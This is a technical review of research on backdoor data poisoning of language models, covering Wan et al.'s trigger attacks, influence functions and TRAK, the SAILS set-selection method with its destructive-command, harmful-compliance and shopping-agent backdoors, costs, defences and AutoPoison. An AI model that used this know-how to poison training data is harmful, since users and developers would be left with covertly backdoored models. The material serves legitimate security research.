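Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, wanted to poison models of up to 11 billion parameters, for which they considered second-order gradients too expensive. They derived a score from a much simpler model instead, a linear classifier that counts words and short phrases. If phrase $j$ occurs $x_j$ times in a text and has weight $w_j$, the classifier calls the text positive with a probability that rises with $\sum_j w_j x_j$. Suppose the attacker adds a text labelled positive that contains the trigger phrase $x_T$ times. The gradient of the training loss with respect to the trigger's weight is

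$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_T} = -\frac{x_T}{1 + e^{\sum_j w_j x_j}}.$$

Training moves weights against the gradient, so a large negative gradient makes the classifier score the trigger as more positive. The gradient is most negative when the trigger occurs often and the classifier already scores the text as very negative. For example, a text with three mentions and a sum of $-2$ gives a gradient of about $-2.6$, while a text with one mention and a sum of $+2$ gives about $-0.12$.

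Wan and colleagues combined the two conditions into one score:

$$\phi(x) = \text{Norm}(\text{count}(x)) - \text{Norm}(p(\text{positive} \mid x)).$$

The count is the number of times the trigger appears. Norm rescales each quantity to range from 0 to 1 over the whole corpus. The probability comes from a language model the attacker has tuned, so the method doesn't require access to the victim's weights.

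In the main experiment, the trigger was the name James Bond and the target behaviour was to classify negative texts as positive. The researchers spread 100 negative texts, relabelled as positive, across five of the ten training datasets. A model with 3 billion parameters then misclassified 92.8% of triggered inputs, averaged over thirteen tasks it had not been trained on. When the researchers used only correctly labelled poisoned examples, the rate fell to 55.6%.

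The ranking had mixed results. With 100 relabelled examples, choosing examples at random did better on unseen sentiment tasks (83.8% against 69.2%), but the ranking did better on unseen toxicity tasks (70.7% against 37.7%). Wan and colleagues kept the ranking because it worked across a wider range of tasks.

A score like this also makes the poison easier to find, because it favours examples whose labels a model rates as unlikely, and these tend to have a high training loss. After two epochs (passes through the data), half of the poisoned examples were among the 6.3% of the training set with the highest loss. Removing that 6.3% and retraining cut the misclassification rate to 35.2%. After six epochs, however, the model had learned the poison, and a defender would have had to discard 53.2% of the data to remove half of the poisoned examples.

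### Influence functions

An attacker with white-box access can replace the word-counting model with the victim model's gradients. The standard tool is the influence function, which statisticians developed in the 1970s and 1980s to find the data points that most affect a fitted model. Koh and Liang (2017) adapted it to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*.

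Suppose training has reached the weights that minimise the average loss over all examples. Now give one example $z$ slightly more weight and let training settle again. The loss on a test example $z_{\text{test}}$ changes at the rate

$$\mathcal{I}(z, z_{\text{test}}) = -\nabla_\theta L(z_{\text{test}})^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z).$$

A negative value means that the extra weight lowers the test loss. The formula resembles the dot product between gradients in the previous section, with the inverse of the Hessian $H$ between them. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss, and it measures how sharply that loss curves in each direction. In directions where it curves sharply, one more example moves the weights little, because moving them further would raise the loss on the other training examples. An attacker replaces the test loss with the triggered loss and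 flips the sign, so that a high score predicts a stronger backdoor.

For a model with a million weights, the Hessian has a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by computing only its product with a vector, which takes about as much compute as an ordinary gradient.

They checked the formula by removing training examples one at a time and retraining. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, predicted and actual changes in loss matched closely. For a small neural network whose training had not converged, the correlation was still 0.86. They also used a variant of the formula to alter training images invisibly. Changing one of the 1,800 training images flipped the classification of a chosen test image in 57% of cases. However, the victim retrained only the last layer of its network.

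These networks were tiny or mostly frozen. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) notes that the result assumes a strictly convex loss, which has a single lowest point. A language model's loss is not strictly convex, so the formula is an approximation of uncertain quality.

### Gradient similarity and TRAK

The main gradient-based scores that Muhamed and colleagues tested share one form. Let $g_i$ be the gradient from training on candidate $i$, with the trigger added and the response replaced by the target. Let $\bar g$ be the average gradient of the triggered loss over a set of reference prompts. Then

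$$s_i = \bar g^{\top} M\, g_i,$$

and the methods differ mainly in the matrix $M$. If $M$ is the identity matrix, the score is the plain dot product. Dividing by the lengths of the two gradients gives the cosine, which ignores how strongly an example pulls and compares only the direction. Influence functions use $M = H^{-1}$.

The choice of $M$ can reverse a ranking. For example, in a model with two weights and $\bar g = (1, 1)$, candidate A with gradient $(4, 0)$ has a dot product of 4, and candidate B with gradient $(0, 3)$ has a dot product of 3, so A ranks higher. If the training loss is four times as steep in the first direction as in the second, $M$ divides the first component by four, which lowers A's score to 1 and leaves B's at 3, so B ranks higher.

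TRAK, short for "tracing with the randomly-projected after kernel", uses a cheaper substitute for the Hessian. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, designed it to trace a model's predictions back to its training data. They first replace the network with a linear approximation around its trained weights, in which each example's gradient serves as its list of input features. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix, which shortens it enormously but roughly preserves the dot products between gradients. On this smaller linear model, a classical formula estimates the effect of each training example on a chosen output $z$:

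$$\tau(z) = \phi(z)^{\top}(\Phi^{\top}\Phi)^{-1}\Phi^{\top}Q.$$

Here $\phi(z)$ is the shortened gradient for the output, and the rows of $\Phi$ are the shortened gradients of the training examples. $Q$ is a diagonal matrix that gives little weight to examples the model already gets right. Park and colleagues average the scores over several models trained on random subsets of the data, then shrink them towards zero, so that the smallest become zero.

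Muhamed and colleagues adapted this to backdoors by setting $M = F^{-1}$, where $F$ comes from the gradients of the clean examples. They shortened each gradient to 512 numbers. Random projection is now a common way to shorten gradients in the field. For example, *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) applies it to every method in its comparison.

To test TRAK, Park and colleagues trained models on 100 random halves of a dataset and compared each model's outputs with TRAK's predictions. TRAK did about as well as methods that need, on average, over 100 times as much computation. This is good evidence that its scores are informative about large random subsets, but only the few highest-ranked candidates matter to an attacker.

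### Scores that misjudge single examples

Muhamed and colleagues gave each scoring method ten oracle queries on the quick versions of their three backdoors and kept the set with the lowest triggered loss:

| Selection method | Date-phrase refusal | Destructive command | Agreeing to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 37% | 57% | 0% |
| Influence function | 38% | 52% | 0% |
| Gradient dot product | 19% | 58% | 0% |
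| Gradient cosine | 25% | 32% | 12% |
| Average random set | 4% | 39% | 28% |

The comparison favours the scoring methods, since each could choose among ten sets, while the last row is a plain average. Even so, all four methods did worse than the average random set on the third backdoor.

Muhamed and colleagues distinguish two possible causes. *Precision loss* means the score is an inaccurate measure of an example's effect on its own. *Additivity loss* means the combined effect of several examples differs from the sum of their individual effects, even if the scores are accurate.

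Muhamed and colleagues measured the loss of precision directly by fine-tuning on each candidate alone and comparing the resulting ranking with TRAK's. The rank correlation was 0.52 for the date phrase, 0.23 for the destructive command and −0.17 for harmful requests. TRAK's top 100 contained 25, 19 and 3 of the true top 100, respectively, compared with the 11 to 13 expected from random guessing. They suggest that a linear approximation around one set of weights does not capture the effects of many epochs of fine-tuning.

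In another test, they ran TRAK separately on ten models and tried each model's chosen set on all ten. For all three backdoors, the best set for each model was one chosen with a different model's gradients. With nine other sets to choose from, a model's own set usually won't be the best, but it sometimes should be if the model's gradients are especially informative about it. This result suggests that white-box access is less valuable for choosing examples than one might expect.

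### Effects that do not add up

Better estimates would reduce precision loss, but a perfect score for each example would still leave the second problem. To show this, Muhamed and colleagues expand the strength of a set into individual effects and interactions:

$$R(S) = c + \sum_{i \in S} a_i + \sum_{\{i,j\} \subseteq S} b_{ij} + \cdots$$

$R(S)$ is the attack success of set $S$. The first sum runs over the examples in the set and the second over every pair of them. $c$ is the success rate without any poison, $a_i$ is the effect of example $i$ alone, and $b_{ij}$ is the extra effect of having $i$ and $j$ together. The dots stand for interactions among three or more examples. Pointwise scoring keeps only the $a_i$ terms, so it ignores *redundancy*, where two examples have less effect together than the sum of their separate effects ($b_{ij} < 0$), and *complementarity*, where they have more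 ($b_{ij} > 0$).

Consider an attacker who may add two examples from a pool of four. A and A′ are near-duplicates worth 20 percentage points each, but they lose 20 points when used together. B and B′ are worth 10 points each and gain 30 together. Suppose that there are no other interactions and that $c$ is zero:

| Pair | Sum of individual scores | Interaction | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
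| A and A′ | 40 | −20 | 20 |
| One of each kind | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| B and B′ | 20 | +30 | 50 |

The individual scores are exactly right, but they rank the pairs in reverse order, so the attacker picks the worst pair. Muhamed and colleagues prove more generally that, for any $k$ of at least two, examples that are slightly weaker alone can form a set that is better by an arbitrarily large margin. A real success rate cannot exceed 100%, which limits the gap in practice.

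Influence functions describe the effect of an infinitesimal change in the weight of each training example, which Park and colleagues point out is equivalent to assuming that effects add. Koh and Liang acknowledged in 2017 that their method relies on the model not changing much, but a backdoor is meant to change the model a great deal on triggered inputs. Koh and Liang also left the effect of whole groups of examples as an open question.

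The strongest evidence of interactions comes from the greedy search for the date-phrase backdoor. Success was 0% with two examples, 33% with three and 76% with four. Muhamed and colleagues treat such jumps as a sign of interaction. The jumps are weak evidence on their own, because several equal reductions in triggered loss could also leave the success rate at zero and then raise it suddenly.

The comparisons between sets of four are more convincing. The four examples with the lowest triggered loss when used alone gave 49%, and four copies of the single best example gave 0%. If effects on the triggered loss simply added up, the four best singles would be the strongest set of four different examples, and four copies of the best one would be at least as strong. But both did much worse than the greedy set. Imprecise scores cannot explain the difference, because the ranking came from real fine-tuning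 runs. However, the figures come from one backdoor on one model.

Redundancy seems to explain much of this. The four instructions in the greedy set concerned astronomy, literature, linguistics and current events. Muhamed and colleagues argue that similar examples push the weights in the same direction and fail to generalise to the range of requests in the test. But the quality of individual examples still matters. One instruction, which asked for a description of the Earth, appeared in 16 of the 22 strongest sets.

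Wan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 2023, when they tried to make a model fail at any task that mentioned the trigger. They spread 756 poisoned examples across different numbers of training tasks. With two tasks, the trigger lowered average scores on unseen tasks by 10.6 points, barely more than the 8.1 points for a clean model. With 36 tasks, the drop was between 42.9 and 46.0 points.

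### Searching too hard for a high score

A larger candidate pool offers more examples with high scores, but it can make the attack less successful. Muhamed and colleagues tested this with two poisoned examples on SmolLM-360M, which is small enough to fine-tune in about a minute. As the pool grew from 900 to 50,000 instructions, the TRAK scores of the chosen sets rose, but attack success fell from 36% to 16%.

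The larger pool contained all 900 original candidates, and the best sets from random search reached about 44% with either pool, so the larger pool itself was no worse. But a high score can reflect either a good example or a large error in the estimate. When the attacker picks the highest score from many more candidates, errors have more chances to produce an extreme score. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes unreliable once someone optimises for it.

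Muhamed and colleagues also give a bound on how much an attacker can lose this way. Let $\widehat R(S)$ be the proxy score of a set and $\eta$ the largest gap between $\widehat R$ and the real success $R$ on any set. If $S^*$ is the truly best set and $S_{\text{alg}}$ the one the attacker picks, then

$$R(S^*) - R(S_{\text{alg}}) \;\le\; 2\eta + \Big(\max_S \widehat R(S) - \widehat R(S_{\text{alg}})\Big).$$

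Searching harder reduces only the term in brackets, which is zero once the attacker finds the set with the highest proxy score. The $2\eta$ remains, and a bigger pool can increase it by adding sets that the proxy scores less accurately. Muhamed and colleagues ran into the same weakness when editing the text of poisoned examples to raise their TRAK scores helped only one of the three backdoors.

### Diversity penalties and larger budgets

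An attacker can correct for redundancy without abandoning individual scores. One standard method, maximal marginal relevance (MMR), comes from work on ranking documents. It picks examples one at a time and subtracts a penalty for similarity to those already in the set $S$:

$$(1-\lambda)\, s_i - \lambda \max_{j \in S} \cos(g_i, g_j).$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary scoring, and with $\lambda = 1$ the score depends only on diversity. On the full version of the date-phrase backdoor, TRAK alone gave 3% to 6% in this experiment, whatever the pool size. The best combination of penalty and pool size gave 76%, close to the 80% from SAILS, Muhamed and colleagues' method based on a learned set scorer. For the destructive command, the best combination gave 49%, against 69% for SAILS.

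These are the best results from a sweep over many settings. The best $\lambda$ for the date phrase changed with the pool size, so an attacker would need extra oracle queries to find it. A penalty also corrects only for redundancy. In the example with four candidates, it would steer the attacker away from choosing A and A′ together and towards one of each kind, for a success rate of 30%. It can't reveal that B and B′ reach 50% together. A greedy search with real oracle queries would also miss this pair, because it would start with A or A′ and could then do no better than 30%.

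The attacker can also test more of the highest-ranked sets. Muhamed and colleagues did this with their strongest scoring method, which combines TRAK with a measure of how similar the model's internal representations of two texts are. Going from 10 queries to 1,500 raised its average success over the three quick backdoors from 40% to 56%. Random search with 1,500 queries also averaged 56%, though the ranking was better for the date phrase and worse for the other two. On SmolLM, however, TRAK reached 54% with 1,500 queries, while random search levelled off at about 44%.

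Individual scoring is most useful when each fine-tuning run takes so long that the attacker can do only about ten. On SmolLM, TRAK reached 36% with ten queries and needed no earlier runs to learn from, but random search overtook it before 100 queries. On the full versions of the three LLaMA backdoors, where a query takes 40 minutes, plain TRAK averaged 30% with ten queries, slightly below the 34% from the best of ten random sets. A greedy version of TRAK, which recalculates the scores after each pick to avoid choosing redundant examples, averaged 49%, although that figure uses the better of two variants for each backdoor.

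## Learning to score whole poison sets

Pointwise scoring estimates each example's effect from gradients and assumes that the effects add up. SAILS, the method Muhamed and colleagues propose instead, avoids both steps by learning from whole poison sets. It fine-tunes the victim model on a few hundred sets, measures how strong each one is, and trains a much smaller model, the set scorer, to predict strength from a set's text. The scorer can rank 500,000 sets in about five minutes, less time than two oracle queries take.

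### The procedure

The name stands for Set-level Audit-Informed Iterative Learned Selection. With the default settings and a budget of 1,500 oracle queries, it works like this:

1. Draw 500 poison sets at random from the candidate pool, fine-tune the model on each, and record the triggered loss.
2. Train the set scorer to predict the loss from the text of the set.
3. Draw 500,000 new sets at random and score them all.
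4. Run oracle queries on ten of them, eight from the top of the ranking and two picked at random. This is the audit.
5. Add the ten results to the scorer's training data, retrain it, and return to step 3.
6. When the budget runs out, keep the set with the best measured result.

The scorer is DistilBERT, a 2019 language model with 66 million parameters, about 120 times smaller than the LLaMA model it makes predictions about. It takes the text of the poisoned requests, concatenated in a fixed order, and outputs a single number. It doesn't use the victim model's internals, so an attacker with oracle-only access can train one.

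Using text as the input also reduces the amount of data needed. In the previous section, the strength of a set was a sum of individual effects $a_i$ and pair effects $b_{ij}$. A pool of 900 candidates has 404,550 pairs, too many to estimate separately from 1,500 measurements. A text model can in principle apply what it learns from one pair to similar pairs. If two questions about planets are redundant, it can lower its prediction for any set with two astronomy questions, including questions that appeared in none of its training sets.

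The retraining in step 5 addresses a different problem, which is that the first scorer has to extrapolate to the sets the search picks. The ten highest-ranked sets out of 500,000 are the top 0.002%, and 500 random sets have only about a 1% chance of including one from that range. Auditing the top-ranked sets provides the missing training data. With the same number of queries, this raised attack success by about 8 points for the date-phrase backdoor, 7 for the destructive command and 3 for harmful requests, compared with labelling only random sets. The two random picks in each round also help, since results began to get worse after about 12 rounds without them.

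### Why the scorer predicts triggered loss

An attacker ultimately wants a high attack success rate, but triggered loss is a better training target for the scorer because it still varies among sets that fail. Most random sets for the date-phrase backdoor have a success rate of exactly zero. If the scorer were trained on success rate, about 410 of the first 500 sets would carry the same label, and it would have to learn from the other 90 or so.

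Muhamed and colleagues trained one scorer on success rates, and it relied heavily on the presence of a single poisoned example. Another scorer, trained on triggered loss, learned patterns that held across different sets.

The loss also takes less compute to measure, since the evaluator only computes the probability of a known response instead of generating new ones. On the quick backdoors, a query takes about three minutes with the loss alone and about ten if it includes generated responses. SAILS also uses the loss to choose the final set, and the researchers then measure that set's success rate on separate test prompts.

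### How much a shortlist can miss

The scorer makes mistakes, so the strongest of the 500,000 candidates may not reach the shortlist. Muhamed and colleagues prove a limit on how much this can cost. Let $A$ be the shortlist of the highest-scoring candidates, $S_{\text{best}}$ the truly strongest of all the scored candidates, and $S_{\text{out}}$ the strongest set on the shortlist. As before, $R$ is real strength and $\widehat R$ is predicted strength. Writing $[x]_+$ for $x$ when it is positive and zero otherwise,

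$$R(S_{\text{best}}) - R(S_{\text{out}}) \;\le\; \big[R(S_{\text{best}}) - \widehat R(S_{\text{best}})\big]_+ + \min_{S \in A}\big[\widehat R(S) - R(S)\big]_+.$$

The left side is the *shortlist regret*, the strength lost by testing only the shortlist. The right side is the amount by which the scorer underestimates the best candidate plus the smallest overestimate on the shortlist.

Suppose the scorer ranks three sets and the attacker can test two:

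| Set | Predicted strength | Real strength | On the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Q | 0.60 | 0.55 | Yes |
| Best | 0.55 | 0.80 | No |

The scorer underestimates the best set by 0.25 and overestimates P by 0.40 and Q by 0.05. The bound adds the underestimate to the smaller overestimate, giving 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. The real loss is slightly less, because the attacker tests both shortlisted sets and keeps Q, which is 0.25 weaker than the best set. The loss would reach 0.30 if Q had a real strength of 0.50 and a predicted strength of 0.55, the same as the best set's.

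The proof takes one line. For any set $S$ on the shortlist, the gap $R(S_{\text{best}}) - R(S)$ equals

$$\big(R(S_{\text{best}}) - \widehat R(S_{\text{best}})\big) + \big(\widehat R(S_{\text{best}}) - \widehat R(S)\big) + \big(\widehat R(S) - R(S)\big).$$

If the best set missed the shortlist, $S$ must have scored at least as high, so the middle term is zero or negative and dropping it cannot lower the total. This holds for every set on the shortlist, including the one with the smallest overestimate.

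The large error on P does no harm, because the oracle query on P exposes it. An attacker who submitted the top-ranked set without testing it would have chosen P, at 0.30. The general bound in the previous section depends on twice the largest error anywhere, so it would allow a loss of 0.80 here, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

The theorem covers only sets that the scorer has ranked. For the quick date-phrase backdoor, the 500,000 candidates are about one in 54,000 of the possible sets, so the best set is almost certainly not among them. The theorem also assumes that the oracle gives exact results. Muhamed and colleagues approximated this on LLaMA with full-batch training, which computes each update from the whole dataset and so removes the randomness of splitting it into batches.

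### Results on the three LLaMA backdoors

On the quick versions of the three LLaMA-3-8B backdoors, SAILS averaged 77% with 1,500 queries:

| Selection method | Oracle queries | Date-phrase refusal | Destructive command | Agreeing to harmful requests | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best influence method for each backdoor | 10 | 42% | 58% | 41% | 47% |
| TRAK with representation similarity | 1,500 | 58% | 68% | 41% | 56% |
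| Best random set | 1,500 | 39% | 76% | 52% | 56% |
| SAILS | 1,500 | 72% | 92% | 67% | 77% |
| SAILS | 3,000 | 78% | 91% | 74% | 81% |
| Greedy search with real queries | 1,600 to 4,500 | 76% | 97% | 61% | 78% |

The paper's abstract reports that SAILS beats the strongest influence methods by 30 points (77% to 47%), but SAILS used 1,500 queries and those methods used ten. At equal budgets, SAILS leads both the strongest influence method and the best of 1,500 random sets by 21 points. An attacker who ran both of these other methods and took the better result for each backdoor would average 62%, using twice as many queries.

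The SAILS figures also come from the strongest of several variants for each backdoor. In a comparison of search strategies, the sampling and ranking in step 3 gave 67%, 88% and 62%, an average of 72%. Another strategy, which starts from one set and keeps swapping single examples to improve the predicted score, gave 72%, 92% and 54%. An attacker who committed to sampling and ranking in advance would still have had a clear lead, but of about 17 points rather than 21. SAILS roughly matches a greedy search that used more real queries on all three backdoors.

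Muhamed and colleagues report a spread of 3% to 80% between poison sets. This matches results for the full date-phrase backdoor, where TRAK alone gave as little as 3% and SAILS gave 80%. The quick version has a wider spread, from 0% for most random sets to 85% for one set from a sweep over settings.

Part of this spread comes from the choice of poison budget. For each backdoor, the researchers used the smallest number of examples that had a noticeable effect, so that differences between sets would show up. On the full versions, sets ranked by gradient cosine had a success rate of zero with four or fewer examples, but the rate rose sharply with more. Near such a threshold, a slightly better set can turn a failed backdoor into a working one. With a much larger budget, most sets would presumably work, and the choice between them would matter less.

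### Where the improvement comes from

SAILS might do better because its scorer captures redundancy and complementarity among poison examples, which scoring each example separately misses. However, Muhamed and colleagues' comparison of scorers suggests that this explains only part of the gain.

They trained each scorer on about 500 random sets and had it rank 300 others whose triggered loss they had already measured. They then averaged the loss of its ten top-ranked sets. For the date-phrase backdoor, random ranking gave 0.861, DistilBERT gave 0.329, and a perfect ranking would have given 0.296. A much simpler scorer did slightly better than DistilBERT, at 0.322. It averages the victim model's internal representations $\phi(x_i)$ of the examples in a set and applies ridge regression, a form of linear regression. Leaving out a constant, its prediction is

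$$w \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i \in S}\phi(x_i) \;=\; \sum_{i \in S}\frac{w \cdot \phi(x_i)}{k}.$$

The right-hand side is a sum with one term per example, so ridge regression is a pointwise score and cannot represent interactions between examples. It also did better than DistilBERT on the destructive command (0.224 against 0.258) and worse only on harmful requests (0.426 against 0.402).

Unlike TRAK, the ridge scorer learns from real fine-tuning runs on whole sets, so its score for an example reflects how well that example tends to work alongside others. Much of SAILS's advantage over gradient methods therefore seems to come from better data about the examples rather than from modelling how they combine. But ranking 300 random sets is an easier test than finding the best of half a million, where interactions may matter more. There is also some evidence that the scorers use interactions, because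 one that passes information between pairs of examples got noticeably worse at ranking sets when trained only on single examples.

Replacing DistilBERT with larger models, including an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA, did not improve the ranking. More labels helped, but 200 gave much of the benefit and the gains tapered off after about 500. Muhamed and colleagues conclude that training data limits the scorer more than model size does.

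A bigger candidate pool can also help if the scorer has enough labels. On SmolLM-360M, expanding the pool from 900 to 50,000 instructions raised SAILS from 60% to 68% but made TRAK worse. With 200 labels or fewer, the small pool gave better results, because each candidate was more likely to have appeared in the scorer's training sets.

### Comparison with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can search without a fixed pool. A language model writes poison sets, each set receives a reward, and training makes highly rewarded sets more likely. Muhamed and colleagues tried this on SmolLM, where an oracle query takes only a minute. The reward was the real triggered loss after fine-tuning on each set, so every reward required one query.

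Reinforcement learning reached a 74% success rate after about 6,500 queries, the highest on SmolLM. SAILS reached 68%. The paper's main text says SAILS used about 370 queries, one eighteenth of the reinforcement-learning total, but an appendix gives about 1,068 for the same 68%, which would be one sixth. SAILS used far fewer queries in either case. The reinforcement-learning result was also the best of four configurations, and the 6,500 queries appear to cover only that one.

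Replacing the real reward with the scorer's prediction saves queries but makes training subject to Goodhart's law again. With a fixed scorer, success stalled at 28%, even with about 1,471 queries used for training and monitoring, because the language model learned to write sets that the scorer overrated. Retraining the scorer every five steps raised success to 56% with about 1,018 queries. On the quick LLaMA backdoors, reinforcement learning against a fixed scorer averaged 67%, compared with 72% for sampling and ranking sets from the pool.

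Swapping examples one at a time can fail in the same way. In some runs, the predicted score kept improving while the actual success rate fell below 10%. Sampling half a million sets at random and testing the few with the best predicted scores is less likely to exploit the scorer's mistakes, and the final oracle queries catch many of those that remain.

### From quick experiments to full-scale tuning

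A query on the full LLaMA backdoors takes 40 minutes, so 1,500 queries would take 1,000 GPU-hours. Muhamed and colleagues instead trained the scorer on about 1,500 quick queries, used it to rank larger poison sets for the full backdoors, and tested only the top ten at full scale. For the date phrase, they trained the scorer on sets of four examples and used it to rank sets of nine.

| Full-scale backdoor | Average random set | Greedy TRAK | Best of 120 random sets | SAILS |
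|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date-phrase refusal | 20% | 48% | 58% | 80% |
| Destructive command | 29% | 43% | 49% | 69% |
| Agreeing to harmful requests | 34% | 56% | 48% | 58% |

The 120 random sets are the fairest comparison, because testing them takes about as much computing time as the whole SAILS procedure, including its quick queries. SAILS beat them by 17 points on average. On harmful requests, it beat greedy TRAK, which used no quick queries, by only two points.

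### Transfer to other victim models

A contributor may not know which model the victim will tune. To test whether a good poison set also works on other models, Muhamed and colleagues took ten sets that SAILS had chosen on LLaMA-3-8B and ten random ones, and fine-tuned nine other models on each. Five of these models were from the LLaMA family, and the others were Gemma-2-9B, Mistral-7B, Qwen3-4B and Yi-1.5-9B. The researchers measured triggered loss rather than attack success.

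The best SAILS set had a lower loss than the best random set on six of the nine models for the date phrase, six for harmful requests and four for the destructive command. That makes 16 wins in 27 comparisons, not much better than chance. Most of the wins were also tiny. On Gemma, for example, the losses for the date phrase were 0.590 and 0.591. Only six wins were by more than 0.1, including a large one for the destructive command on LLaMA-3.2-3B (1.43 against 2.19).

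The worst failure was the destructive command on Mistral-7B. The best SAILS set had a loss of 0.438, while the best random set had a loss of 0.006, so the model trained on that random set was almost certain to output the command. On LLaMA-2-7B, neither kind of set came close to planting the date-phrase backdoor. Both had a loss of about 2, which corresponds to a probability of roughly 14% for each token of the refusal.

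The comparison also overstates how well an attacker without access to the victim's model would do, because it takes the best of ten sets separately for each target. Such an attacker cannot test sets on the target and has to commit to one. When the researchers averaged each fixed set's loss over all nine models, the best SAILS set beat the best random set for all three backdoors, but for the destructive command the margin was under 1% of the average random loss. Transfer between models is therefore weak and unreliable, and SAILS mainly benefits attackers who can query the victim model or a closely related one.

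### Code, shopping and a model behind an interface

Muhamed and colleagues also tested the method on tasks less similar to the three main backdoors. In one, Qwen3-4B turns plain-English requests into shell commands. The trigger is a file path under a particular folder, and the target behaviour is a command that would download and run an attacker's script. The researchers used a reserved web address and never ran the command. They added 12 poisoned examples to 200 clean ones. With 1,200 queries, SAILS reached 67%, against 47% for the best random set and 28% for TRAK with ten queries.

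Another test used WebShop, a simulated online store in which a language-model agent searches, clicks and buys on a user's behalf. The attacker wants the agent to buy one specific $690 pair of sneakers whenever someone asks for sneakers, whatever their size or budget. The trigger is the subject of the request. Each poisoned example is a complete shopping session, and a poison set contains two sessions chosen from a pool of 200. There are only 19,900 possible pairs, so the scorer could rank them all.

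After training on 750 random pairs, the scorer found a pair that succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 84% for the best of the 750. With 100 test requests, chance could explain this seven-point gap. The scorer's top picks as a group are more impressive, with reported success rates from 67% to 91%. Random pairs averaged 8.5%, and only about one in 20 reached 66%.

The attack on Kimi-K2.5 tested oracle-only access. Muhamed and colleagues labelled 100 random pairs of poisoned examples, then ran five rounds of 20 audits each, for a total of 200 queries. SAILS reached 72% on the date-phrase backdoor, compared with 46% for the best of 200 random pairs and 16% for the average pair.

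The 72% is a little optimistic. After the 200 queries, the researchers tested ten more pairs and reported the highest success rate among them on the test prompts, so luck on those prompts helped determine which result they reported. Results also varied by about 7 points between repeated training runs through the service. But these effects are probably too small to explain a gap of 26 points.

### What the search costs

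Muhamed and colleagues estimate that one quick backdoor costs an attacker $75 to $150 in computing. Their run times are largely consistent. At three minutes each, 1,500 queries take 75 GPU-hours, and training the scorer, ranking the candidates and testing the last ten sets bring the total to about 76. But this breakdown includes only one pass over 500,000 candidates. With ten audits per round, the default procedure needs 100 rounds to use up the budget, and retraining the scorer and ranking the candidates in every round could add as much as 17 hours.

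Paying $75 to $150 for 76 hours on an H200 implies $1 to $2 an hour, which is below current prices. Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026) lists $4.59 an hour, or $2.29 for spot capacity, which the provider can withdraw. Hyperbolic's *How Much Does an NVIDIA H200 Cost in 2026?* (2026) gives the company's own July price, $3.49. AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing* lists reserved H200s at $5.97 to $6.87. At these rates, 76 hours would cost about $174 to $522.

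The original estimate was probably reasonable when prices were lower. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) reports that one-year contracts for the H100, a slightly older chip, rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026. H200 rental prices have risen 160% since January, according to figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. If Jarvislabs' price had followed that trend, it would have been about $1.77 in January.

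Even at $522, an individual could afford the search, but some backdoors cost much more. Fine-tuning the shopping agent took 25 minutes per query, so 750 queries required over 300 GPU-hours, or about $1,400 at Jarvislabs' standard rate. An attacker who doesn't know which variant of SAILS will work best may also have to pay for more than one search.

### Limits of the method

SAILS automates only the choice of examples. A person still picks the trigger and the target behaviour, and changing either may mean starting again. The date-phrase refusal and the destructive command use the same trigger and pool of instructions, but the ten examples most typical of the strongest refusal sets were not among the best for the command. Muhamed and colleagues expect the method could search over triggers and examples together, but have not tried it.

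The search also optimises only for attack strength and ignores whether the chosen examples look suspicious. The researchers did not test the resulting sets against active defences, such as methods that look for poisoned examples by their unusual activations inside the model. A set that scores best on triggered loss might be easier or harder to detect than a random one.

Diluting the poison by doubling the number of clean examples, with the poison sets unchanged, cut success to 0% for all three backdoors under full-batch training. This is less surprising given that the poison budgets were close to the smallest that worked at all. Dilution is a problem for an attacker who only contributes data, but not for a customer of a tuning service, who also chooses the clean data.

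Most developers use mini-batch training, which updates the model after each small batch of examples. When Muhamed and colleagues repeated the test with batches of 32, the backdoors partly survived the extra clean data. Results varied widely between random seeds, with some runs reaching up to 71%. With the original amount of clean data, the SAILS sets still outperformed the best influence sets on average under mini-batch training.

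The researchers attribute the survival to the noise that small batches introduce, but the number of updates may be just as important. Both kinds of training made 50 passes through the data at the same learning rate. Full-batch training makes one update per pass, or 50 in total, while training on about 400 examples in batches of 32 makes 13 per pass, or 650 in total. The full-batch model may have escaped the backdoor only because it trained for fewer steps. A longer full-batch run would help to separate the two explanations.

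## Language models and agents that write poisoned data

An attacker can have a language model write the poisoned examples, and in more recent systems the trigger as well, instead of choosing among existing examples as SAILS does. Generating examples takes much less computing than a search, but well-written examples do not necessarily make a strong backdoor.

### AutoPoison

Shu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning*, automated the writing of poisoned answers. Their pipeline, AutoPoison, starts from an ordinary training pair $(x, y)$. The attacker attaches an extra instruction $c$ to the request, such as an instruction to mention a certain brand, and sends both to a capable language model $O$. The poisoned example combines the original request with the new answer:

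$$(x,\, y) \;\longrightarrow\; (x,\; O(x \oplus c)).$$

The extra instruction never enters the training data. Virtual prompt injection, from the same year, uses the same method, but its attacker also has a model write requests on a chosen topic. Shu and colleagues instead took random requests from an existing dataset, so their attack has no trigger. They wanted the fine-tuned model to mention the brand, or to refuse reasonable requests, whatever the user asked about. They call the writing model an "oracle", but it only produces text and is unrelated to oracle queries.

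A person still chose the target behaviour, wrote the extra instruction and decided how many examples to poison. The attack became more effective when the researchers replaced their one-line instruction for refusals with a more elaborate one.

The researchers tested AutoPoison on three sizes of OPT, Meta's family of open-weight models, with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters. The training data consisted of 52,000 instruction pairs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrote the answers in 1% to 10% of them. For comparison, they also made poisoned answers by inserting a short phrase with the brand name at a random point in each original answer.

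AutoPoison had a larger effect than the mechanical version, and larger models were more susceptible. The effect also appeared on a test set of about 15,000 human-written requests, although the training data came from a language model.

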